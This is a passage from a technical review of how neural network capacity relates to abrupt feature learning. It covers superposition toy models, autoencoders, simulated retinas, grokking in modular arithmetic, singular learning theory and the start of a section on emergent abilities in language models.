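Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test of the size threshold itself in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on web text with examples of two artificial tasks inserted: comparing symbols in a hidden order and adding numbers that wrap round like hours on a clock. Only the larger models learned the rare versions of the tasks. Neighbouring model sizes differed by a factor of 3 to 15, so the experiment can't distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one.

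Huang and colleagues also studied how small models fail by withholding a rare task for a while and then showing all the missed examples together, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. In a simplified network, a narrow model learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, because updates from common tasks overwrote it. A wider model retained enough to build on. The language models also did worse with longer gaps. If only frequency and capacity mattered, as in Gu and colleagues' theorem, the gaps would make no difference. The theory of best allocation therefore leaves out some effect of training, even where it gets the thresholds about right.

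The simplified network also has a best allocation, which Huang and colleagues worked out exactly. The network solves a mixture of linear tasks through a layer of width $N$. Each feature has a utility, the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task, and the best network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utilities. This is a knapsack problem in which every item is the same size, so there is never a reason to drop one feature to fit a bigger one. The best network of any width therefore keeps every feature that the best narrower network keeps.

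## Do networks switch features abruptly as they get wider?

Huang and colleagues' simplified network keeps its old features as it gets wider, and so does the linear autoencoder, a much older system. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input into a narrow hidden layer and then reconstruct the input from that layer. In both systems, researchers choose the features in the data, so they can check what happened to each one. Capacity in this section means width, the number of dimensions in the hidden layer. Because the task is to reproduce the features, any feature represented in the hidden layer also affects the output, so the network is tracking it.

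### One dimension at a time

In a linear autoencoder, each hidden number is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that the best network of width $m$ keeps only the $m$ principal components with the largest variances. They also proved that the error has no other local minima, so training can't get trapped at a worse set of components.

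For the three independent features that illustrated reverse water-filling, with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, a network of width 1 reproduces the first feature exactly and has an error of 1.25 from the other two. The error falls to 0.25 at width 2 and zero at width 3. Each feature goes from absent to perfect in one step because a dimension here holds a number of unlimited precision, whereas extra bits made a feature more precise gradually. But each new dimension adds the next component without changing the earlier ones.

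Here too, a narrow network represents correlated features as a blend. Suppose two of the inputs are height and weight, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. At width 1, the network keeps only their average, which is something like overall size, and outputs it for both. A probe for height would explain 90% of the variance in height, even though the network can't distinguish a tall, thin person from a short, heavy one. The network tracks height separately from weight only when the second dimension adds the difference between them.

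The best solution determines which combinations of inputs the network passes on, but not which neurons carry them. Any rotation works equally well, so a component that sits in one neuron at width 2 may be spread over all three neurons at width 3.

### Three fates of a feature

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made one important change to this system. Their network is

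$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where $x$ is a list of $n$ features, $h$ is a hidden layer of width $m$, and $x'$ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stands for feature $i$ in the hidden layer.

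Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features, whatever their sparsity. With it, the network may ignore a feature ($W_i$ is close to zero), give it a dimension of its own at right angles to all the others, or put it in superposition, where its direction overlaps with those of other features. For example, with five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data gives the two most important features a dimension each and ignores the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it arranges all five as a pentagon.

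The simplest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. If the network sets $h = x_1 - x_2$, a positive $h$ indicates the first feature and a negative $h$ the second. ReLU sets the other feature's output to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect unless both features are active. When they are, each output is off by the smaller of the two values, which adds an average of $1/6$ per unit of importance to the loss.

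Let $p = 1 - S$ be the chance that a feature is active, and let the features have importances of 1 and $I$. The average losses of the three natural arrangements are then

- $I\,(p/3 - p^2/4)$ if the network ignores the extra feature,
- $p/3 - p^2/4$ if it ignores the original feature, and
- $(1+I)\,p^2/6$ if the two share the dimension.

The best arrangement depends on which of these is smallest.

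| Chance of being active, $p$ | Extra feature ignored if $I$ is below | Extra feature gets the dimension if $I$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| over 0.57 | 1 | 1 |

Between the two thresholds, the features share the dimension. If they are active more than about 57% of the time, sharing is never best, and the extra feature takes over the whole dimension as soon as it becomes more important than the other. At every threshold, the lowest achievable loss has a kink and the best arrangement changes abruptly, just as with the coarse and fine schemes. Elhage and colleagues mapped the thresholds by training ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity, and the trained networks switched between arrangements much as the calculation predicts.

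These sharp boundaries appear when importance or sparsity changes at a fixed width, so they don't show that a wider network would switch features. To see the effect of width, Elhage and colleagues made all features equally important and sparse, and used far more features than dimensions. The number of features the network learned was then proportional to its width.

The arrangement of features can also change shape abruptly. In the pentagon network, making one feature slightly rarer than the others distorts the pentagon a little. When that feature is about 2.5 times rarer, the network stops representing it and arranges the other four in two opposite pairs. This is the point where the pairs begin to have a lower loss than the pentagon. Training often gets stuck in the worse arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

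### How features divide the dimensions

To find out who gets how much of a limited width, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, defined each feature's share of a dimension as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a share of 1, each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and each feature in a regular pentagon has 2/5. The shares can't add up to more than the width.

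In the best network, giving slightly more of a dimension to any feature that has only part of one would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal value is above this amount even at a full share, and nothing if its marginal value is below it even at the start. As with the archivist, the outcome depends on whether returns diminish, in which case features share dimensions, or increase, in which case each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

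Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer neurons than features. The weight $v_i$ is the feature's importance. The shape of the returns depends on the features' kurtosis $k$, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and then takes any value in a range around zero with equal probability, has $k = 1.8/p$. When $k$ is above 3, the best shares are

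$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{t} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

except that anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. The number $t$ is whatever makes the shares add up to the width.

Suppose four features with importances of 8, 4, 2 and 1 are each active one time in five, so that $k = 9$.

| Width | $t$ | Share of 8 | Share of 4 | Share of 2 | Share of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
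| 1 | 9.6 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Widening this network lowers $t$, which never reduces any feature's share. If the features are active more than 60% of the time, $k$ is below 3 and returns are increasing. The network then gives whole dimensions to the most important features and nothing to the others. This makes the change with width more abrupt, but the wider network still represents every feature the narrower one did.

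The guarantee for Scherlis and colleagues' network may not carry over to Elhage and colleagues' network. The first network can divide its dimensions among features in any proportions, because all the overlapping features form a single large group. In the second, features tend to form small groups, such as opposite pairs, and each group takes up a whole number of dimensions. Many features' shares there stay close to half a dimension. These indivisible groups are a little like the whole features in the knapsack problem, where a larger budget can push a feature out.

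### Ten thousand equal features

With only a handful of features, adding or dropping even one changes a large fraction of the total. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues, but with 10,000 features, all equally important and, at first, equally frequent. An average of $\bar{E}$ features are active in each input, with $\bar{E} = 50$ in the main experiment.

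Narrow networks split these identical features into two clusters. Features in one cluster have vectors of substantial and nearly equal length, while those in the other have vectors close to zero. Wide networks have only one cluster, and every feature's vector has substantial length. The narrow networks already use superposition, since they always represent more features than they have dimensions, but they leave some features out.

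To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4},$$

where $s_i$ is the length of feature $i$'s vector. If $k$ vectors have the same length and the others are zero, $r$ equals $k$. The fraction $r/n$ serves as the order parameter, the physicist's name for a quantity that tells two phases apart. It is below 1 up to a critical width $m^*$ and equal to 1 above it. As width grows, $r/n$ rises to 1 without a jump, so Guo and colleagues call the transition continuous. It is also perfectly sharp only in the limit of very many features.

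The critical width grows as

$$m^* \sim \bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}}.$$

For the distribution of values in the main experiment, their approximation gives a leading constant of 1, and so a critical width of about 265 when 50 of 10,000 features are active. The trained networks represented every feature at widths of 350 and above. Doubling the total number of features would raise the predicted width only to about 300, while doubling the number active at once would raise it to about 460. In compressed sensing, the same expression gives the number of measurements needed to recover a signal that is mostly zeros.

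How can the fraction grow smoothly if each feature is either in or out? Part of the answer is that half-length vectors work badly. The network's output for feature $i$, before the bias and the ReLU, is

$$s_i^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j,$$

and the second term is crosstalk, the interference from other active features. Halving $s_i$ cuts the feature's own signal to a quarter but cuts the crosstalk only to a half, so a short vector among long ones mostly picks up noise. Shortening all the vectors together doesn't help either, because signal and crosstalk shrink equally. Leaving some features out altogether does help, since it reduces the crosstalk on those that remain.

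The other part is that each new feature adds crosstalk to all the features already there, so room for one more becomes steadily more expensive. Let $f = r/n$. Dividing Guo and colleagues' approximate loss by the loss of a network that ignores everything leaves

$$1 - f + \frac{m^*}{2m}\,f^2.$$

The term $1-f$ is the error from ignored features. The last term is the crosstalk, which grows with the square of $f$ because there are more represented features and each one gets interference from more others. The best fraction is $f = m/m^*$ until it reaches 1.

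| Width, as a multiple of $m^*$ | Fraction represented | Loss relative to ignoring everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.125 |

With 10,000 features, each one that enters changes $f$, the fraction represented, by only 0.0001, so the total looks smooth. $f$ has a kink at $m^*$, but in this approximation the loss has the same slope on both sides and only its curvature changes. Below $m^*$, the loss falls slowly as the network discards fewer features. Above it, every feature is already represented and extra width reduces crosstalk, so doubling the width halves the loss. The trained networks' loss curve bends around $m^*$ in roughly this way. The formula assumes that many features are active at once but that they are a tiny proportion of the total, and the experiments only approach that limit.

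Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten seeds, and the fraction of features represented hardly varied. But the features are interchangeable, so only chance determines which ones a narrow network represents. Suppose there are 10,000 features, and two separately trained networks have room for 5,000 and 6,000 of them. If chance picks the two sets independently, the wider network will lack about 2,000 of the 5,000 features that the narrower one represents. A researcher who compared the two might conclude that added width had reorganised the network, but a second network of the original width would lack even more of those features, about 2,500.

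Real features differ in how often they occur, which makes the choice of features to represent much less arbitrary. When Guo and colleagues made the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $i^{-\epsilon}$, the network tended to represent the common features first and the rarest last. The critical width rose with $\epsilon$, since representing the rarest features reduces the loss less. The loss fell because the network could give the common features more room, which reduced the crosstalk affecting them.

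The two clusters merge when the frequencies are very unequal. They remain clearly separate up to an $\epsilon$ of about 1, but at $\epsilon = 2$ even narrow networks have vectors of every length, from long ones for common features to short ones for rare features, with no gap between represented and ignored features. English word frequencies roughly follow this law with an exponent close to 1. If the features inside a language model are similarly distributed, the network may be near the point where features no longer enter at a definite width.

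There is some evidence that the critical width matters for real language models. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a larger language model. When the networks were narrower than a width that scaled as $\bar{E}\log(n/\bar{E})$, their loss plateaued at a level Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

### New cell types in a simulated retina

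The eye has a similar problem, because everything it sends to the brain has to pass through a limited number of output neurons, the retinal ganglion cells. These come in 30 to 50 types, depending on the species. Cells of the same type respond to the same kind of signal, such as slow brightening or fast dimming, and together they tile the visual field in a pattern neuroscientists call a mosaic.

Jun, Field and Pearson (2022), in *Efficient coding, channel capacity, and the emergence of retinal mosaics*, simulated retinas with 40 to 200 cells. They adjusted each cell's position, spatial filter and response over time so that the whole retina conveyed as much information as possible about natural videos at a fixed average firing rate. The cells settled into distinct types, although the researchers hadn't specified any in advance. Small retinas had only types that respond to slow changes. As the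 number of cells increased, types that respond to faster changes appeared at a series of critical points, and each new type gathered light over a larger area than the ones before it.

Their explanation is based on how much information each added cell contributes. While a mosaic still has gaps, each new cell covers a new part of the visual field and contributes almost as much as the last. Once the field is full, further cells only sharpen the picture, so they contribute less. Eventually the first cell of a new type would contribute more than another cell of an old type, and a new mosaic begins. In a simplified version that Jun and colleagues analysed mathematically, the old mosaics then keep growing, but more slowly, because added cells are now shared with the new one.

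This resembles reverse water-filling, with cells in place of bits, and no cell type disappears as the retina grows. When a new type appeared in the simulations, though, the existing ones shifted and responded to a narrower range of frequencies, because the new type now covered part of their range. A cell that had been the retina's only source of information about motion might come to respond mainly to slow motion. An experimenter who had learned to interpret its responses in a smaller retina would then get slightly wrong answers.

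The critical points also depend on what the retina sees. When Jun and colleagues used only slow videos, the retina never developed fast cell types. The sharp division into types also depends partly on the model's design. They restricted each cell's response over time to a family of curves based on the biology of the eye, and without that restriction the filters spread out evenly over time. They don't report how much the results vary between runs, so the order in which types appear is more certain than the exact number of cells at which each type appears.

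### When data, rather than width, is the limit

All these systems had as much data as they could use. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer that is limited by the number of examples. Each input consists of $d$ random numbers, and the label depends on only a few features, each a weighted sum of those numbers. The network has to discover the right weighted sums from $n$ examples. The important quantity is the ratio $\delta = n/d$, the number of examples per input dimension.

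Some features are easy to find because the label, or some function of it, is correlated with them. A sufficiently wide network starts to pick these up within a few steps of training at any fixed $\delta$. Other features are hard to find, such as one whose square is the label. The label then gives the feature's size but not its sign, so positive and negative cases cancel out in any average. A single task can contain both kinds of feature. For example, when the label depends on two features and swapping them doesn't change it, their sum is generally easy to learn and their difference is hard.

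Montanari and Wang derive a threshold $\delta_{\mathrm{NN}}$, measured in training examples per dimension, for learning hard features. Training first follows the steepest slope, which leads to the easy features, until the surface of the loss is nearly flat. It can then progress only along a direction in which the surface curves downwards. Such a direction stands out and points partly towards the hard features only if the number of examples per dimension is above the threshold. They prove this change in curvature, but its link to what training learns is a hypothesis that their simulations support. For a single neuron learning a squared feature, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension, close to the point where trained networks began to succeed. The best algorithm known needs only 0.5 examples per dimension.

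Width affects this threshold indirectly. In a wide network, each neuron has its own threshold and $\delta_{\mathrm{NN}}$ is the lowest of them, so with more neurons, there is a greater chance that one will learn the feature early. A single neuron's curvature also includes a term that, for the usual loss functions, can only bend the surface upwards, and this term becomes negligible in wide networks. Both effects tend to lower the threshold as width grows. But each neuron's threshold also depends on the errors that the whole network still makes, which change with width, the loss function, the activation function and the starting point. Width therefore doesn't affect the threshold in the same way in every network.

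Widening the network doesn't change the ratio $n/d$, because $d$ is the size of the input. But if a large model trained on more data learns a feature that a small model lacks, the cause may be that the larger dataset crossed a threshold. A small model trained on that larger dataset might have learned the feature too.

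## What does sudden learning during training say about capacity?

Networks can also change abruptly during training. In grokking, a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Its width and parameter count, the measures of capacity in this section, stay the same throughout, so grokking can't show directly what extra capacity does. But researchers have worked out what happens inside grokking networks in unusual detail, and several of their explanations involve one solution overtaking another, as with the coarse and fine schemes.

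Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered the effect using tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. In their best-known example, a small transformer trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and was tested on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half hardly moved for 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to 1,000,000.

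That rise looks sudden partly because the graph's time axis is logarithmic. On an ordinary axis, the flat stretch would take up only about the first tenth of the run. The delay also depends on the amount of data. In a task that involved combining permutations, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose together.

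### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then worked out the algorithm it had learned:

1. The network places each input on a circle. The number $a$ goes to the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
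2. It adds the two angles, using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$. Sums past 113 wrap round automatically, because a full turn leads back to the start.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.
4. It adds up these scores for several values of $k$ and outputs the answer with the highest total.

For 60 + 70, the right answer is 17, which scores 1 at every $k$. With only one value of $k$, some wrong answer would score $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.998$, almost as high. This network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the five waves line up only at the right answer.

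Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output to confirm that it uses these waves. Deleting the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the key frequencies left in its output. It falls as the network forms the circuit, the set of components that together carry out the algorithm. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed from the output. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit instead of memorised answers.

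| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | memorisation | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | circuit formation | starts to fall | rises | high |
| 9,400–14,000 | cleanup | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network therefore built the circuit well before it could add new pairs correctly. Its accuracy on those pairs rose during cleanup, when weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removed what remained of the memorised answers.

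Accuracy can fail to reflect the circuit's growth because it depends only on which answer scores highest. Suppose that on an unseen pair, the memorising part of the network initially adds 10 points to a wrong answer and the circuit adds nothing to the right one. Over training, the memorising part's contribution falls steadily to 0 while the circuit's rises steadily to 10. The network's answer changes only once, halfway through. Similarly, the archivist's colleague was no use until accurate enough to change the archivist's answer.

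Excluded loss is a kind of intervention, so it also shows when the network starts tracking the position of the sum on the circle. The network was already using that position to answer training pairs thousands of epochs before it could answer new ones. Its tracking changed gradually, even though its performance on new pairs changed suddenly.

Nobody could have computed these measures during the run, because the key frequencies were known only at the end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say they can't predict when the jump will come.

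### Weight decay as a price

Why would a network give up a solution that already answers every training example correctly? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it switches to a cheaper one. With weight decay, training minimises

$$\text{error} + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters and $\alpha$ acts as a price on it. Even when every answer is right, the network can reduce its error further by raising the scores of the right answers. An efficient circuit produces high scores from small parameters. Grokking occurs when a circuit that generalises is more efficient than one that memorises, but takes longer to learn.

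Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a circuit that implements the rule needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. The two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues measured them separately, using random labels to force memorisation and large training sets to obtain networks that relied on the rule. In both cases, the size of the weights followed the prediction.

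The researchers who proposed the theory also used it to predict an effect nobody had reported, which they named ungrokking. They further trained networks that had learned the rule, using only a small part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on unseen pairs fell to nearly zero, although the networks had seen nothing new.

That threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay. Doubling the strength, $\alpha$, doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the same circuit still has the smaller penalty. The traveller, by contrast, switched from the train to the bus when information became easier to acquire, because choosing the bus required more information.

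Varma and colleagues also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of the critical size. At least six settled on a mixture of the two circuits, and one of these reached 83% accuracy on unseen pairs. Such mixtures are rare, and they attribute the usual sharpness of the switch to the lack of circuits in between efficient general ones that are learned slowly and inefficient memorising ones that are learned quickly. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, which probably vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, so this explanation gives no reason to expect one sharp switch in a language model.

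Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' best-known run didn't use it. Varma and colleagues accept this and suggest that some other effect of training also favours efficient circuits.

### Neurons that switch one by one

In physics, a first-order transition occurs when one distinct state replaces another as the most stable, as happens between liquid water and vapour. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives such a transition for networks trained with random noise until their statistics stop changing.

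In one of their tasks, the label is the sum of a linear and a cubic term in a hidden weighted sum of the inputs. Let $\Phi$ be the overlap between a neuron's weights and the hidden weights. The probability of finding a neuron at $\Phi$ is proportional to $e^{-d\,S(\Phi)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $S$ is a curve determined by the training conditions. With many inputs, nearly all neurons sit where $S$ is lowest. When there is little data, this is at an overlap of zero. As the amount of data increases, other low points form near overlaps of 1 and −1, and eventually they become as low as the one at zero.

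Only some of the neurons then switch, because each switch reduces the network's error and makes switching less advantageous for the rest. The low points therefore stay tied over a range of conditions, and the two kinds of neuron coexist, like droplets in vapour. Each neuron changes abruptly, but the network's output changes gradually, with a kink at each end of the range. In a version of the theory for modular addition, the error shrinks by 30% over this range. The traveller on a growing budget similarly took the bus on more and more days.

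Unlike most accounts of grokking, this one makes a prediction about width. In the task with the cube, the transition occurs when

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N}$$

reaches about 30.2. Here $n$ is the number of examples, $N$ the width, $\sigma^2$ the noise and $\sigma_a^2$ the scale of the output weights. Doubling the width with everything else fixed halves $u$, so the network needs about 1.4 times as many examples to reach the transition. A network just past the transition could therefore lose a feature when someone widens it. That depends on leaving the other settings alone, whereas engineers often adjust them along with width. The theory also describes networks that have finished training, so it doesn't explain the long delay.

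Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking is a true phase transition or only a steep change. They kept the network the same size and enlarged the task, using addition modulo primes of up to 397, with 50 seeds per setting. As the prime grew, the network's internal activity reorganised over a narrower range of training-set sizes. The largest variation between seeds also kept growing, whereas it would have levelled off if the change were smooth. This is good evidence for a real transition over the simple smooth alternative they tested. But the seeds near the threshold didn't form the two clusters expected in a first-order transition, and Bi and colleagues leave the type of transition open.

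They chose the prime as their measure of size because changing a network's width or parameter count produces a different kind of system rather than a larger version of the same one. Even if grokking is a true transition in their sense, that doesn't establish whether networks go through one as they get wider.

### Accuracy against complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a general formula for when a learner should switch solutions. It describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting of the parameters and weights each one by how well it fits the data. With $n$ examples, the solution with the most weight is approximately the one with the lowest

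$$nL + \lambda \ln n.$$

$L$ is the solution's average loss. Here $\lambda$ measures complexity, not the price of information. It describes how precisely the parameters have to be set. As $\varepsilon$ decreases, the share of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. In ordinary statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, but it can be much lower in neural networks because many changes to their parameters leave the output the same.

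Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a complexity of 5, and an accurate one has a loss of 0 and a complexity of 50.

| Examples, $n$ | Simple solution | Accurate solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 246 | 461 | simple |
| 20,000 | 450 | 495 | simple |
| 22,500 | 500 | 501 | nearly tied |
| 25,000 | 551 | 506 | accurate |

The simple solution's loss adds a penalty of 0.02 per example, while the accurate solution's extra complexity adds a total penalty of only $45 \ln n$, which grows ever more slowly with the number of examples, $n$. The accurate solution becomes the preferred one near $n = 22{,}500$. The change is steep but not quite a jump, since the accurate solution's share of the weight rises from 1% to 99% over about 500 examples.

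A change in capacity could cause the same flip even if the amount of data stayed fixed. If a wider network could implement the accurate solution with a complexity of 40 instead of 50, the crossing would move to about 17,000 examples. With 20,000 examples, the narrow network would then favor the simple solution and the wide network would favor the accurate one. But if the extra width raised both complexities by the same amount, the crossing wouldn't move. Size therefore matters only if it affects the two solutions differently, and we can't tell from the formula alone whether it does.

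The formula also leaves out training time. From the start of training, it favors the less complex of two solutions that fit the training data perfectly. The delay in grokking must therefore come from how training finds solutions.

### What happens when the network is larger

A sudden jump during one training run does not imply a jump across model sizes once training is finished. Suppose networks of every size eventually learn the same rule, and one with 100,000 parameters takes 10,000 epochs. In Song and Ye's experiments (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026), the time needed to learn fell roughly as the 1.11th power of the parameter count. At that rate, if a researcher stops every run at 15,000 epochs, networks with more than about 70,000 parameters will have learned the rule and smaller ones won't. Longer runs would move this apparent threshold to smaller sizes.

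Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000 on half of the table for division modulo a prime. The smallest networks learned neither the training half nor the held-out half. Somewhat larger ones learned both at the same time, and the largest typically memorised the training half first and generalised later. Extra width therefore produced this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, but the mid-sized and largest networks both ended up learning the rule.

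Song and Ye found that learning speed explains the onset of grokking better than whether a network has enough capacity to memorise its training set, since networks with well over that capacity still generalised immediately. They measured separately how long networks took to learn the rule and to memorise an equal amount of random data. According to their fitted formula, a network takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise random data that fill half its capacity, while one five times larger takes about 37 for the same data. Larger networks also learn the rule faster, but this time falls less steeply with size, so above some size memorisation comes first. Across ten primes, ranking by the size at which the two times were equal gave almost the same order as ranking by the size at which grokking began, although grokking began at sizes about a third smaller.

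When data are scarce, a network's size can also determine which solution it learns. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained one-layer transformers of different widths to add modulo 113, with 11 seeds per setting. With 3,000 training pairs, networks of width 64 learned the rule almost perfectly, while those of width 32 needed 4,000 pairs to do as well.

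With 2,600 pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs fell and then rose again as networks got wider. The narrowest networks learned part of the rule because they had too little room to memorise every pair. Networks with widths of 24 to 40 memorised every pair and got no unseen pairs right. Still wider networks partly recovered the rule. Added capacity therefore led networks to lose a feature that smaller ones tracked, and further capacity brought it back. With 4,000 pairs or more, the dip disappeared and accuracy improved steadily with width. Song and Ye used even larger training sets, which may be why they saw no such dip.

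Huang and colleagues averaged over seeds and mostly tested widths four apart, so their results don't show whether individual networks switch all at once. The reversal is still the clearest case so far of trained networks losing a feature because they are larger.

A second experiment is closer to language-model training because it combined a rule with rote learning. Huang and colleagues added thousands of subtraction problems with random answers to the 3,000 addition pairs. Networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger to learn addition. The researchers suggest that a network needs far more capacity than the random answers take up before it can use the rest for the rule. But raising the number of random answers from 3,000 to 6,000 hardly changed the size required, which doesn't fit easily with that explanation. They also varied depth and width together and reported only the best of three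 runs, so the 1,570-fold figure is weak evidence about a typical network.

The order in which tasks become learnable may carry over between model sizes better than the timing does. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) tested networks with about 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters. At each size, it used the same measure to rank 36 runs by when they began to generalise, with correlations of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.84.

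### From arithmetic to language

Language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so there is no obvious point at which they have memorised it. To work around this, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase had not.

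Models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones for all five grammatical patterns in the final analysis. Random divisions of the same test sentences rarely produced such a long lag, so group size alone doesn't explain the order. Models with 35 and 130 million parameters generally showed the same order. The lag varied with grammatical pattern and model size, but the largest model's learning rate was half that of the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

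The resemblance to grokking is limited. A model could have learned a grammatical rule from other phrases, so the unfamiliar group tests new wording but not necessarily a new rule. Muckatira and colleagues also selected patterns that the models learned neither very early nor very late, and dropped a sixth pattern that showed no lag. Their results show that delayed generalisation can happen in language models, but not how often. They are sceptical of an earlier study that reported grokking in large mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each input). That study tested the models' abilities after further training and had no separate set of unseen examples, so the original training may not have caused the reported pattern.

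### Predicting the switch

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, looked for a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the final algorithm. They measured how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation along direction $k$, out of $d$ directions, their measure is

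$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln d}.$$

The measure equals 1 when the variation in internal activity is the same in every direction and 0 when it all lies along one. In small transformers learning modular arithmetic, the measure fell below about 0.61 in all ten seeds, on average 1,020 steps before the networks generalised. When Truong and colleagues mixed the internal activity to keep the measure high, they delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, which suggests that the fall contributes to generalisation and is not just a by-product.

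They also fitted a formula that forecasts the time remaining before grokking, with an average lead of 12,370 steps and a typical error of 4.1%. The 95% prediction interval was much wider, at 6,000 steps either way. In simpler networks without attention, the measure fell but no grokking followed, so a low value doesn't guarantee grokking. The threshold was also different for a task with permutations, so researchers have to calibrate it on runs in which grokking has already happened. No such runs exist for a new task in a model larger than any trained before.

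## Are the sudden abilities of larger language models real?

Grokking happens within a single network, but language models have also seemed to gain abilities suddenly from one size to the next. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models' results. In this section, capacity means parameter count, except where an experiment varies the number of layers or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to draw information from). Wei and colleagues mostly plotted scores against training compute, the total calculation in a training run, which rose roughly in step with parameter count in most of the model families they studied.

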